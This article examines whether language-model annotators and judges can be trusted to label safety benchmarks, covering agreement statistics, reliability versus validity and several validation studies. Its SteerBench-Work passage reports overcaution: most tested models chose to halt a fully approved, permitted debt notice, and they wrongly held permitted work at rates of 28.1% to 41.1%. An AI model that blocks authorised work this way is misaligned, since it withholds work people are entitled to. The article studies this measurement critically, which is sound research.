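# Validity of language-model annotators for labelling safety and evaluation benchmarks

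## What labels, answer keys and agreement figures are

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score AI systems. Each item has a label, the category that counts as correct, such as "unsafe request" or "answer B". Benchmark builders have long relied on people to assign these labels, but they increasingly use language models instead. They defend the resulting labels by reporting how often the models agree with an answer key or with human annotators. Researchers disagree about what these agreement figures prove.

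A benchmark item's label determines which models pass it. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 short scenarios in which a software agent is about to take an action with real consequences. The tested model reads the request, the proposed action and the evidence, then decides whether the agent should proceed or hold for a human. In one scenario, a debt-recovery agent has a single notice in its queue, for an overpayment of 2,840 Australian dollars. Three checking services have approved the legal authority, the recipient's eligibility and the due process, and the label is "proceed". In its companion scenario, which resembles Australia's Robodebt scandal, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices by a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and the label is "hold". Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 conditions, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting.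 All 30 chose "hold" for the mass mailing, but 24 also chose "hold" for the single notice and so failed that item. If the single notice were labelled "hold", the same answers would make those 24 pass and the other six fail.

The full set of labels is the answer key. Here the builders wrote the key themselves, and three people then labelled the scenarios as a check. The majority of the three matched the key on 87.7% of scenarios. But when Serdar and Mertayak rescored the models against the majority's labels, the rate at which models wrongly held permitted work rose from 28.1% to 41.1%. Under the builders' key, the models had done 34.6 points worse on reversed scenarios, like the single debt notice, than on the famous incidents behind them, and the rescoring shrank that gap to about 4 points.

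### Annotators, judges and codebooks

An annotator assigns labels, and a model annotator is a language model that does so in place of a person or alongside one. A model judge grades another system's response, often with the reference answer in view. People did both jobs by hand for *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). As annotators, they wrote 250 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. For example, asking how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, is safe, but asking how to "kill a person" is not. They then read each chatbot's answers and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, which is the kind of work that model judges now do.

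Annotators usually work from a codebook, a set of written instructions that defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. Writing one takes practice on real material. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) describes how two tax-law specialists built theirs. They first read and discussed ten Italian tax judgments, looking for recurring ambiguities such as legal issues that partly overlap. They then annotated ten more separately, compared results, discussed their differences, and used the remaining disagreements to write the final version. The main result was a definition of what counts as a legal issue.

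An annotator works key-blind when it sees neither the answer key nor the label that the item's author intended. Serdar and Mertayak had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro audit their benchmark's key this way, and the majority of the three models matched the key on 97.2% of scenarios. When the same models took the benchmark as test-takers, they matched the key on only 78% to 88% of scenarios by majority of five trials, depending on the model and setting. Agreement with the key seems to depend on how the question is posed as well as on the model.

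In blind double-coding, two people label the same items without seeing each other's labels. The tax specialists did this for 20 of the 50 judgments on which they tested a model. The two people nearly always disagree on some items, and settling those disagreements, by discussion or through a third person, is called adjudication. Röttger and colleagues had two of three authors label each chatbot response, and all three then discussed every mismatch. Raw agreement ranged from 93.8% to 98.4%, depending on the chatbot. Agreement figures are meaningful only when calculated from the labels before adjudication, because adjudication removes the disagreements.

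Discussion does not always produce consensus. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds its answer key from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the key includes only labels given with strong confidence. Human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs is still estimated at 77%.

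Some answer keys contain errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that a detector of AI misbehaviour seemed to raise four false alarms about refusals on the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark. Three of the four responses were explicit refusals that the key lists as "no refusal", so an annotator who read them correctly would have lost agreement. Errors can be much more common. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that at least 27.3% of the test labels in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, are likely wrong, though that estimate relies on automated relabelling.

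### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because some agreement would happen anyway. Two people who choose between two labels at random, without even knowing what property they are looking for, will match about half the time, as Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, point out. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

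κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two annotators label 100 requests as safe or unsafe. In a balanced set, both call 45 requests safe, both call 45 unsafe, and they disagree on the remaining ten, with each annotator calling five of those safe. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each annotator used each label half the time, so by chance they would agree on "safe" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and on "unsafe" for another 0.25. Expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

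If unsafe requests are rare, the two annotators might agree that 85 of 100 requests are safe and 5 are unsafe, and again disagree on ten. Raw agreement is still 0.90. But each annotator now calls 90 of the 100 requests safe, so by chance alone they would agree on "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and on "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So p_e is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

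The annotators disagree ten times in both sets, but chance would have produced 50 disagreements in the balanced set and only 18 in the skewed one. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance, so it is 0.80 for the balanced set and 0.44 for the skewed one. A rare label therefore lowers kappa even when the number of disagreements stays the same. Agreement on which requests are unsafe is also weaker in the skewed set, where each annotator flagged ten requests and they had five in common. In the balanced set, each flagged 50 and they had 45 in common.

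Several measures related to kappa are widely used. Fleiss's kappa extends kappa to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered or numerical scales. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so that a dominant label no longer lowers the figure. For two labels, its estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. The table below applies kappa and AC1 to the two worked sets and to two more that statisticians use as warnings, one from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) and one from Lombard and colleagues.

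| Set of 100 items | Both "safe" | Split | Both "unsafe" | Raw agreement | Chance term in kappa | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 + 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skewed | 85 | 5 + 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| No shared "unsafe" (Shankar and Bangdiwala) | 90 | 5 + 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Exactly chance (Lombard and colleagues) | 81 | 9 + 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

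Real safety labels show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models from five companies judge a chatbot's answers (Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-Mini and Command A). The judges agreed 99.77% of the time about whether the chatbot had refused 300 English requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.40 because the chatbot hardly ever refused. On 56 requests about violence and other overt harms, where refusals were common, raw agreement was lower at 95.47%, but alpha was 0.90. The judges agreed 73.77% of the time about whether the answers to the first group of requests were safe, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance.

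Agreement figures can also compare people with one another. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked an automated annotation system on 25 records of AI research work. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067.

Statisticians have called this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox since 1990, and they mostly treat it as a fault in kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the problem can arise when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 instead. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, uses the same reasoning to conclude that its annotators were reliable. Its kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator never used the rarer label, while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high. Vishnubhotla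 and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that high raw agreement with low alpha shows that one label dominates, and is little evidence about whether the judges can be trusted.

For safety benchmarks their reading seems better, because the rare label is often the one the benchmark exists to find. The last row of the table is a reason for caution about AC1, since those two annotators share only a habit of choosing "safe" and still score 0.78. A kappa of zero doesn't prove that annotators were guessing, either. If one annotator never used the rare label, kappa is zero however good the other is, and the sample cannot show whether the pair would recognise a rare case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together. An older proposal, which Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement separately for each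 label. In the skewed set that gives 0.94 for "safe" and 0.50 for "unsafe", which is probably what a user of the benchmark most needs to know.

Authors often describe kappa values in words. The usual scale comes from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch: up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these cut-offs, and other authors use different ones. The three human raters in Serdar and Mertayak's check reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.69, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but only "fair to good" on Joseph Fleiss's own. It is also below 0.80, the level that would satisfy most methodologists according to a survey of rules of thumb in Lombard and colleagues. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical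 methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that the bands do not apply to AC1, and that one can compare kappas between studies only in broad terms, because each kappa depends on the mix of labels in its study.

### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure reliability, which is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far a label captures the construct, meaning the property it should capture, such as harmfulness or deception in a safety benchmark. Lombard and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. For example, under a codebook rule that any request about killing is unsafe, two annotators would both mark the question about killing a Python process as unsafe, along with every question like it. They would agree perfectly, and all of those labels would be wrong. No agreement statistic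 can detect a shared error like this, which is a mistake that several annotators make on the same item for a common reason.

Human coders can agree on a label that an expert rejects. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained human coders and five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified teachers' messages to an AI platform. An education specialist then compared pairs of classifications without knowing who or what had produced them. For several categories, the specialist rejected the human coders' shared interpretation in favour of the models'. The specialist could also be wrong, but the coders' agreement alone would not have shown that their labels were open to question.

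A shared codebook makes a poor definition harder to notice. For *CompOrca* (2026), a set of labels marking whether AI responses comply with requests, the first author wrote both the codebook that the two human annotators used and the prompt for the model. Agreement between those annotators shows that they applied the definition consistently, but not that the definition is good.

Medical statisticians sometimes use "reliability" and "validity" differently. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement between two raters is often called reliability, and agreement with a gold standard is often called validity. This usage is harmless when the gold standard is accurate. But when a benchmark's answer key contains errors like those in JailbreakBench or MedCalc, matching it is more like agreeing with another annotator.

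Writers on model annotators take three main views of what agreement proves. Some hold that a model can replace human annotators if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* follows this logic when it compares its model's 95.7% agreement with the experts to the experts' own 92.6%. Others accept model labels only alongside an independent human sample. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), for example, a person's blind labels supply the error rates for correcting the model judges' totals. A third group holds that agreement of any kind is insufficient. They can cite *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 model judges and found that high consistency on repeated runs often masked a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

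## How language models are used to label benchmark items

Benchmark builders use language models for four jobs: confirming the label that an item's author intended, labelling items from scratch, voting in a panel, and grading the responses of tested systems. Many benchmarks combine several of these. What an agreement figure can prove depends on which job the model did and what information it was given.

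### The four uses

Builders often use a model to generate items that fit a chosen label. For example, they might instruct it to write a message that contradicts an earlier conversation. The item then has an intended label before anyone has checked that the label is correct, and another model call can confirm it. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) describes a typical check. The checking model receives the draft message and a few dated excerpts from the conversation, and decides whether sending the draft would contradict them. The check is key-blind, meaning that the prompt leaves out the intended label, and the pipeline discards items that fail. Because the model is not given the rest of the conversation, it can confirm only that the excerpts support the label. Serdar and Mertayak also used a key-blind check when they had three models re-label their scenarios in an audit.

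When a model labels items from scratch, its labels become the answer key. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had models sort 3,133 prompts from four existing benchmarks into requests for working code and requests for information. The models saw each prompt, a definition of both categories and eight worked examples. They could not have seen an answer key, because none existed for this distinction. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate from 0 to 10 how much harm a request could cause. GPT-4o saw the request and the scale, and rated only the plainest wording of each request. Versions with disguised wording received the same score.

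In a panel, several models label the same item separately, and their votes decide the label. The members see whatever a single annotator would see, and they can also be key-blind. Young and Moody used five models and required three matching votes. *BabelSafe* (2026) shows five models the safety rule that an item might break, and keeps the item only if at least four agree. Benchmark builders usually pick models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

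A model can also label items alongside people. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled 27,819 cases with the action a safety system should take (allow, warn, review or refuse), and they disagreed on 4,032. A model labelled the cases independently and disagreed with the people on another 932, where the two people had agreed. All 4,964 cases went to adjudication. If only people had labelled the cases, those 932 would probably have entered the answer key without further review.

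Grading is different because the label applies to a tested system's response. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o saw the prompt and the response but no reference answer. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used two models to score both the written reasoning and the final answers of 15 AI systems. These judges also had no reference answer and saw only the prompt, the text and a set of safety rules. If a question has a reference answer, the judge usually needs to see it, in which case the grading is not key-blind.

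A judge given a reference answer can still accept wrong answers. Panda cites an April 2026 audit by Penfield Labs of LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations. The audit found that a commonly used GPT-4o-mini judge accepted 62.8% of deliberately wrong answers, and that 99 of the 1,540 answers in the key contained errors that affected scores. For parts of TWIST that have not been built yet, Panda proposes mixing wrong answers with right ones and using a judge only if it rejects at least 95% of each type of wrong answer. Unlike measuring agreement with people, this tests the judge directly against known errors.

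### History: model-labelled safety tests before 2025

By 2022, researchers were using language models to write adversarial prompts and to evaluate the results. In 2023, work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues on the chatbot tests MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena set out the general method of using a model as a judge. Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that a panel of smaller models from different companies judged better than one large model.

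Young and Moody report that Rajiv Movva and colleagues found GPT-4's ratings of conversational safety correlated at 0.59 with the reference labels, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator. Few benchmarks of malicious code had comparable checks. According to Young and Moody, their labels generally came from one or two annotators or from an earlier benchmark that nobody had independently validated, and the builders rarely published reliability statistics.

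### One pipeline from start to finish

TWIST tests whether software that remembers past conversations can stop its user from sending a mistaken message. Panda built it for MindTwin, which sells such software, and this description covers the September 2026 version. Each item is a draft message to someone in one of ten long recorded conversations. A "contradicting" draft conflicts with the record, such as one that asks how the recipient's banking project is going although the recipient has said that they lost their job as a banker. An "aligned" draft fits the record. A "hard negative" also fits but looks suspicious, perhaps because it asks whether the recipient's plans have changed.

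GPT-4o wrote about 490 items, and simple code rejected those with obvious faults. The code required the evidence to come from the recipient, since GPT-4o often attributed one speaker's remarks to the other. It also required contradicting items to quote a remark word for word, which removed drafts that only mentioned something absent from the record. GPT-4o then served as the checking model described above. A contradicting draft passed only if GPT-4o found that the draft contradicted the excerpts and that the excerpts stated the relevant fact by themselves. Of the 200 items that passed, 74 were contradicting, 62 were aligned and 64 were hard negatives.

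Next, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash labelled the 200 items without seeing the key of intended labels. (Panda gives no version numbers for the last two models.) All three matched the key on 115 items, and a majority matched it on another 43. On 34 items many of the votes were abstentions, and on 8 a majority voted against the key. These counts measure agreement with the key, not agreement among the models. Panda used them for triage and reviewed the 8 items as probably bad before any human annotation.

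Having GPT-4o on the panel is circular, as Panda acknowledges, because GPT-4o also wrote the drafts it votes on. If it misreads a remark and so writes a draft that fails to contradict it, it is likely to misread the remark in the same way when it votes, and its vote then counts as evidence for the wrong label. Only one of the other two panel members has to agree for that label to win a majority. The agreement between Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash does not depend on GPT-4o's vote, but it was only moderate (kappa = 0.55).

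Two people, Panda and someone from outside, then labelled all 200 items in random order, also without seeing the key. They gave the same verdict on 61 of the 62 aligned drafts and 62 of the 64 hard negatives, but on only 36 of the 74 contradicting drafts. Overall, they agreed on 159 of the 200 items, a raw agreement of 79.5%, with a kappa of 0.565.

Two people independently marked the same 31 items as impossible to judge from the excerpts alone. Of these, 26 came from two late batches that GPT-4o had written to reach a quota of contradicting drafts. GPT-4o had already answered nearly the same question about every contradicting draft and had approved them all. This is probably the most useful result in the validation, because it shows that a model without access to the answer key approved a large group of items that both people found defective.

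The two people then discussed 61 items. Panda led the discussion, and they could see the three models' votes. They kept 22 items and dropped 39, including 36 contradicting drafts. On the remaining 161 items, kappa was 0.851, above the 0.8 target Panda had set in advance.

Removing items on which the annotators disagreed is enough to raise kappa from 0.565 to 0.851, so the rise does not mean that they had become more consistent. With this mix of labels, a kappa of 0.851 on 161 items corresponds to about eight disagreements, compared with 41 in the full set. Panda calls only 0.565 an unbiased estimate of reliability because it covers every candidate that the pipeline produced, whereas 0.851 covers a selection that the annotators made after seeing where they disagreed. The paper's abstract gives only 0.851.

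Neither figure measures how reliably new annotators would reproduce the final key. Panda plans to measure this by having a third person label the 161 items. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini received only the relevant excerpts, they detected all 38 contradictions left in the key, which Panda treats as independent support. This support is weaker than it looks because models from the same three families had voted on these items, and the people deciding which to keep could see the votes.

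Panda also concludes from the kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash that models cannot replace people on this task. That inference seems too strong, since the kappa between the two people was only 0.565 on the same items. The 31 defective items are a better argument for keeping people involved.

### How safety benchmarks validate their labels

TWIST is unusual in publishing figures from before and after filtering, along with both annotators' answers. Safety benchmarks more often support their labels with a short validation study. The table summarizes four examples, all from 2026.

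| Study | Model annotators or judges | Sample | People | Were they blind to the models' labels? | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Moody | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-5, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2,488 prompts | None | Not applicable | 0.876 among the models |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 3,000 responses | 18 bilingual employees | Not stated | 0.64 between model and people; 0.67 between people |
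| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 items for each person; total not stated | 35 "qualified annotators" | Not stated | 0.901 for harm severity; average of 0.790 for nine response labels |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 80 texts, each with 20 scores | Three, not described | Not stated | 0.708 (reasoning) and 0.741 (answers) between models and people; 0.623 and 0.683 between people |

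Young and Moody describe their models' agreement as "almost perfect" and offer the resulting 1,554 code requests as a standard set for other researchers. The kappa of 0.876 covers only the 2,488 prompts for which all five models returned a usable label, although their abstract gives it for all 3,133. It also combines prompts that are easy to classify with harder ones. According to the panel, two of the four sources consist entirely of code requests. In CySecBench, which supplied 1,820 of the prompts, verbs such as "design" and "examine" can introduce a request for code or for something else, and kappa was 0.775.

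Young and Moody also report that every prompt reached a majority. With five votes between two labels, one label always gets at least three, so only failed model calls could have left a prompt undecided. A pilot had also included categories for mixed and unclear prompts, which they removed partly because agreement was lower. The high agreement on the final labels therefore partly reflects the fact that the models could not label a prompt mixed or unclear. The distinction between code and information is also fairly literal, so the result may not apply to labels such as "harmful". Young and Moody acknowledge that they have no human baseline and suggest that anyone who needs one should relabel a sample.

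Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used human annotators as well as GPT-4o, and conclude that GPT-4o's judgments aligned well with the human ones. The 18 annotators were company employees who spoke English and at least one of the languages, and a senior reviewer adjudicated the final labels. Their spreadsheet had columns for the prompt, the response and the name of the tested system, but none for GPT-4o's label, so they may well not have seen it, although the paper does not confirm this. More than one person labelled a subset of the responses, and the kappa between people was 0.67. Agreement between GPT-4o and people ranged from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi.

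The annotators' instructions mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, including an overlap between two of its labels. An appropriate refusal could count as "safe", but "refusal" was also a separate label. In the published examples, GPT-4o marked a reply that discouraged arson as safe and one that declined to teach shoplifting as a refusal. A separate review of 400 responses found 33 unsafe responses that GPT-4o had marked safe and 15 harmless ones that it had marked unsafe, so it understated the share of unsafe responses in that sample by 4.5 percentage points.

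The kappas in *MME-Safety* are higher, but the evidence does not quite support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's judgment is comparable to that of human experts. They compared GPT-4o with the majority vote of their annotators but do not report how often the annotators agreed with one another, so there is no human figure to compare the kappas with. They also do not say what qualifications the 35 annotators had. Every percentage they give for an individual label is a multiple of 1/180, which suggests that the study used about 180 distinct items, with roughly four votes on each. For the severity of harmful responses, they converted GPT-4o's scores to rankings before comparing them with people's judgments, so the kappa of 0.853 on that label measures whether GPT-4o put responses in the right order and gives little evidence about whether its scores were right.

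Li and colleagues report that people agreed with each other less than they agreed with the model judges, and conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgments. Each annotator gave 1,600 ratings, but these cover only 80 texts, and a judge produced all 20 scores for a text in a single call. By comparison, people re-annotated 1,000 items for *TRACE* (2026) and reached a kappa of 0.84 with its labels. Li and colleagues also balanced their sample across types of failure, but serious failures are rare in their full data, where the same judges could have a lower kappa. Both judges were among the 15 systems being evaluated.

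GPT-4o is an old model, so the figures in *IndicSafe* and *MME-Safety* are weak evidence about current judges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested newer judges on 90 chatbot responses, which two people each checked for a particular kind of undesirable behaviour. Kappa with the human labels was 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.72 for a judge from another company, compared with 0.76 between the two people. These figures are no higher than many of those for GPT-4o, but the items and labels differ too much for the comparison to show whether judges have improved.

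Three studies in the table used people, but none reports whether those people could see the models' labels. This omission is serious because a person who sees a plausible label may accept it. Other benchmarks do describe their blinding. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, two experts labelled outputs without seeing the reference labels, the automated scores, the name of the tested model or each other's judgments. The researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the uncertain cases. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled each of 251 items without seeing the model judge's labels. After eight items were removed because they were ambiguous or had several defensible labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.742. *LPS-Bench* (2026) had two people label 216 agent runs separately, but compared its automated judge with their labels only on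 the 210 runs where they agreed.

A validation study also needs records that others can check. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) withdrew the human-agreement results in its submitted draft because the researchers could not recover the completed label sheets. They kept the design as a proposal, with the judges' labels stored separately from the file annotators would see. A later version of the label file contains only two unsafe labels among 200 items, too few to show whether people and models agree on what is unsafe.

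## The view that a model which agrees as well as a person can replace one

Benchmark builders accept human labels even though annotators disagree with one another. If a builder hired a fourth annotator who agreed with the first three as often as they agreed with each other, the builder would keep the new labels. Supporters of replacement apply the same standard to models. They argue that a model that meets it is as good as another human annotator and costs far less. They also argue that anyone who wants stricter proof from a model must explain why human annotators didn't have to provide it.

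The argument does not assume that human labels are correct. When a model and a person label a request differently, either may be wrong, or careful readers could label the request either way. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that comparing a model with one set of human labels cannot distinguish these possibilities. They compared models with people, and people with one another, on the same texts. Their results are probably the best evidence for this view.

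### People and models on the same political texts

Nakamura and colleagues took 14 published political-science studies that had sorted texts into categories. Thirteen came from three leading journals. They added the other, on whether governments present climate change as a security threat, because such a specialised concept might be hard for models. For each study they picked one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random. Three people and 13 models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), then labelled the texts using identical codebooks. The people had no training and did not discuss hard cases, so they had no information about the task that the models lacked.

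Agreement between the people depended heavily on the question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for attacks on an opponent but −0.02 for emotive language in parliamentary speeches. The table splits the studies into the seven where the people agreed more and the seven where they agreed less. The last two rows show how much the models disagreed with one another, on a scale from 0 (all 13 gave the same label) to 0.5 (an even split).

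| | Seven more reliable studies | Seven less reliable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Average alpha between people and each model, leaving out Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Disagreement among models where people were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models where people were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement fell on the same studies. The models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the people. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce a figure of roughly 0.25. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or vague rules rather than faults peculiar to models.

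They also recruited five specialists, two for the climate study and three for a study of World Bank loan conditions. For each study, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Agreement between specialists was 93% on the first group and 60% on the second, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. The three original coders had the same agreement rates. The sample is small, but it suggests that disagreement among models can help identify items that experts would also dispute.

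A clearer codebook helped both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a study of Cold War advisers, in which annotators judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When the people and models relabelled the same 100 texts, alpha between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the people and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

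The three coders were Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, all doctoral students in political science. They knew what they hoped to find, and in the codebook experiment they relabelled texts they had already seen, under rules they had just written. That could explain part of the rise in their agreement with one another. It explains the models' improvement less convincingly, although a model will match people more often if the people become more consistent. GPT-5.5 also helped to draft the original codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to follow.

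Nakamura and colleagues addressed some of these worries by repeating the comparison on three further studies that had detailed codebooks and labels from other people. In one, the original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about 0.44 with them. In another, on nostalgia in party manifestos, the original coders reached 0.56 with one another, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.57. So the result does not depend on Nakamura and colleagues' own labels. A harder problem is that the main comparison measured models against a low level of human agreement. Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did, and that their results do not show how models compare with trained experts.

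Whether a model agrees "as well as a person" can depend heavily on which person it is compared with, and a crowd worker would be an easy standard to meet. The study also included 165 American crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. They agreed with the three coders much less than the models did. On the texts that the specialists found easy, two crowd workers gave the same label only 60% of the time.

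### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with one another

In the seven less reliable studies, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the people more than the people agreed with one another. The model judges that Li and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. Models can produce this pattern just by being more consistent than people, so it does not show that they understood the instructions better.

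Suppose that each item has a usual label, meaning the one that most people would give. Each person gives the usual label on 80% of items and departs from it on the rest, independently of everyone else. With two labels to choose from, two people match if both give the usual label (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of items. A model that always gives the usual label agrees with each of them on 80%. More generally, if people give the usual label with probability p and the model does so with probability q, the model's advantage is:

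(q − p)(2p − 1)

A model agrees with people more often than they agree with one another whenever it gives the usual label more consistently than they do and they give that label more than half the time. This holds even if the usual label is wrong. For example, if most people misread a question about killing a Python process as dangerous, a model that always misreads it will agree with them more often than they agree with one another.

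Some dataset builders treat consistency as the goal. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) describes a collection of 23.6 billion web documents that a small model labelled by topic, type and quality. One aim for the labels is "correctness", which the company defines as annotators, human or model, giving a document the same labels far more often than they would by chance. This is a definition of reliability. The small model learned from the labels of a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and its agreement with annotators was within 3% of the larger model's. The small model could also have easily learned any mistake that the larger one made consistently, and the two models' agreement on that mistake would count as a success.

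### The alternative annotator test

Two similar averages do not settle how close a model has to come. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer, which the law-exam benchmark LEXam uses. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has five steps:

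1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the left-out person, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
2. Award the item to whichever has the higher share, or to both if they tie. The model's score, ρ_f, is the share of items it wins or ties. The person's score, ρ_h, is the same for the person.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the person's score, because human labels are slower and more expensive. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's score is significantly higher than what is left, that is, whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.
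4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several related tests.
5. Count the people the model has beaten. It passes if it has beaten at least half.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts.

For example, suppose A, B and C label 100 requests as safe or unsafe, and the allowance is 0.1. The three people agree with one another on 80% of requests on average, and a model also agrees with them on about 80%. With three people and two labels, most requests end in a tie. The left-out person loses a request only when the other two people and the model all choose the other label. The model loses only when all three people choose the other label, which happens on eight requests.

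| Person left out | Requests the model wins | Requests the person wins | Ties | ρ_f | ρ_h | p-value with allowance | p-value without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 78 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The model beats A and B only because of the allowance, and it does not beat C. It still passes, because two wins out of three are enough.

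Some allowance is reasonable, since a model exactly as good as a person could hardly ever be shown to be significantly better. But the recommended allowances are generous, and they grow with the expertise of the people. Against experts, a model can score almost 20 points lower and still win the comparison if there are enough items. For a safety benchmark, this seems backwards. An expert's label costs more, but a mistake in the answer key that an expert would have caught does as much damage as any other. Calderon and colleagues do say that researchers should consider the consequences of mistakes when they set the allowance.

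They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well out of date. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. But the overall results hid large differences between questions. One dataset contained replies to queer teenagers who had asked for emotional support, with ten questions about each reply. GPT-4o passed on the dataset as a whole. On individual questions, all six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four others, which often called for more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

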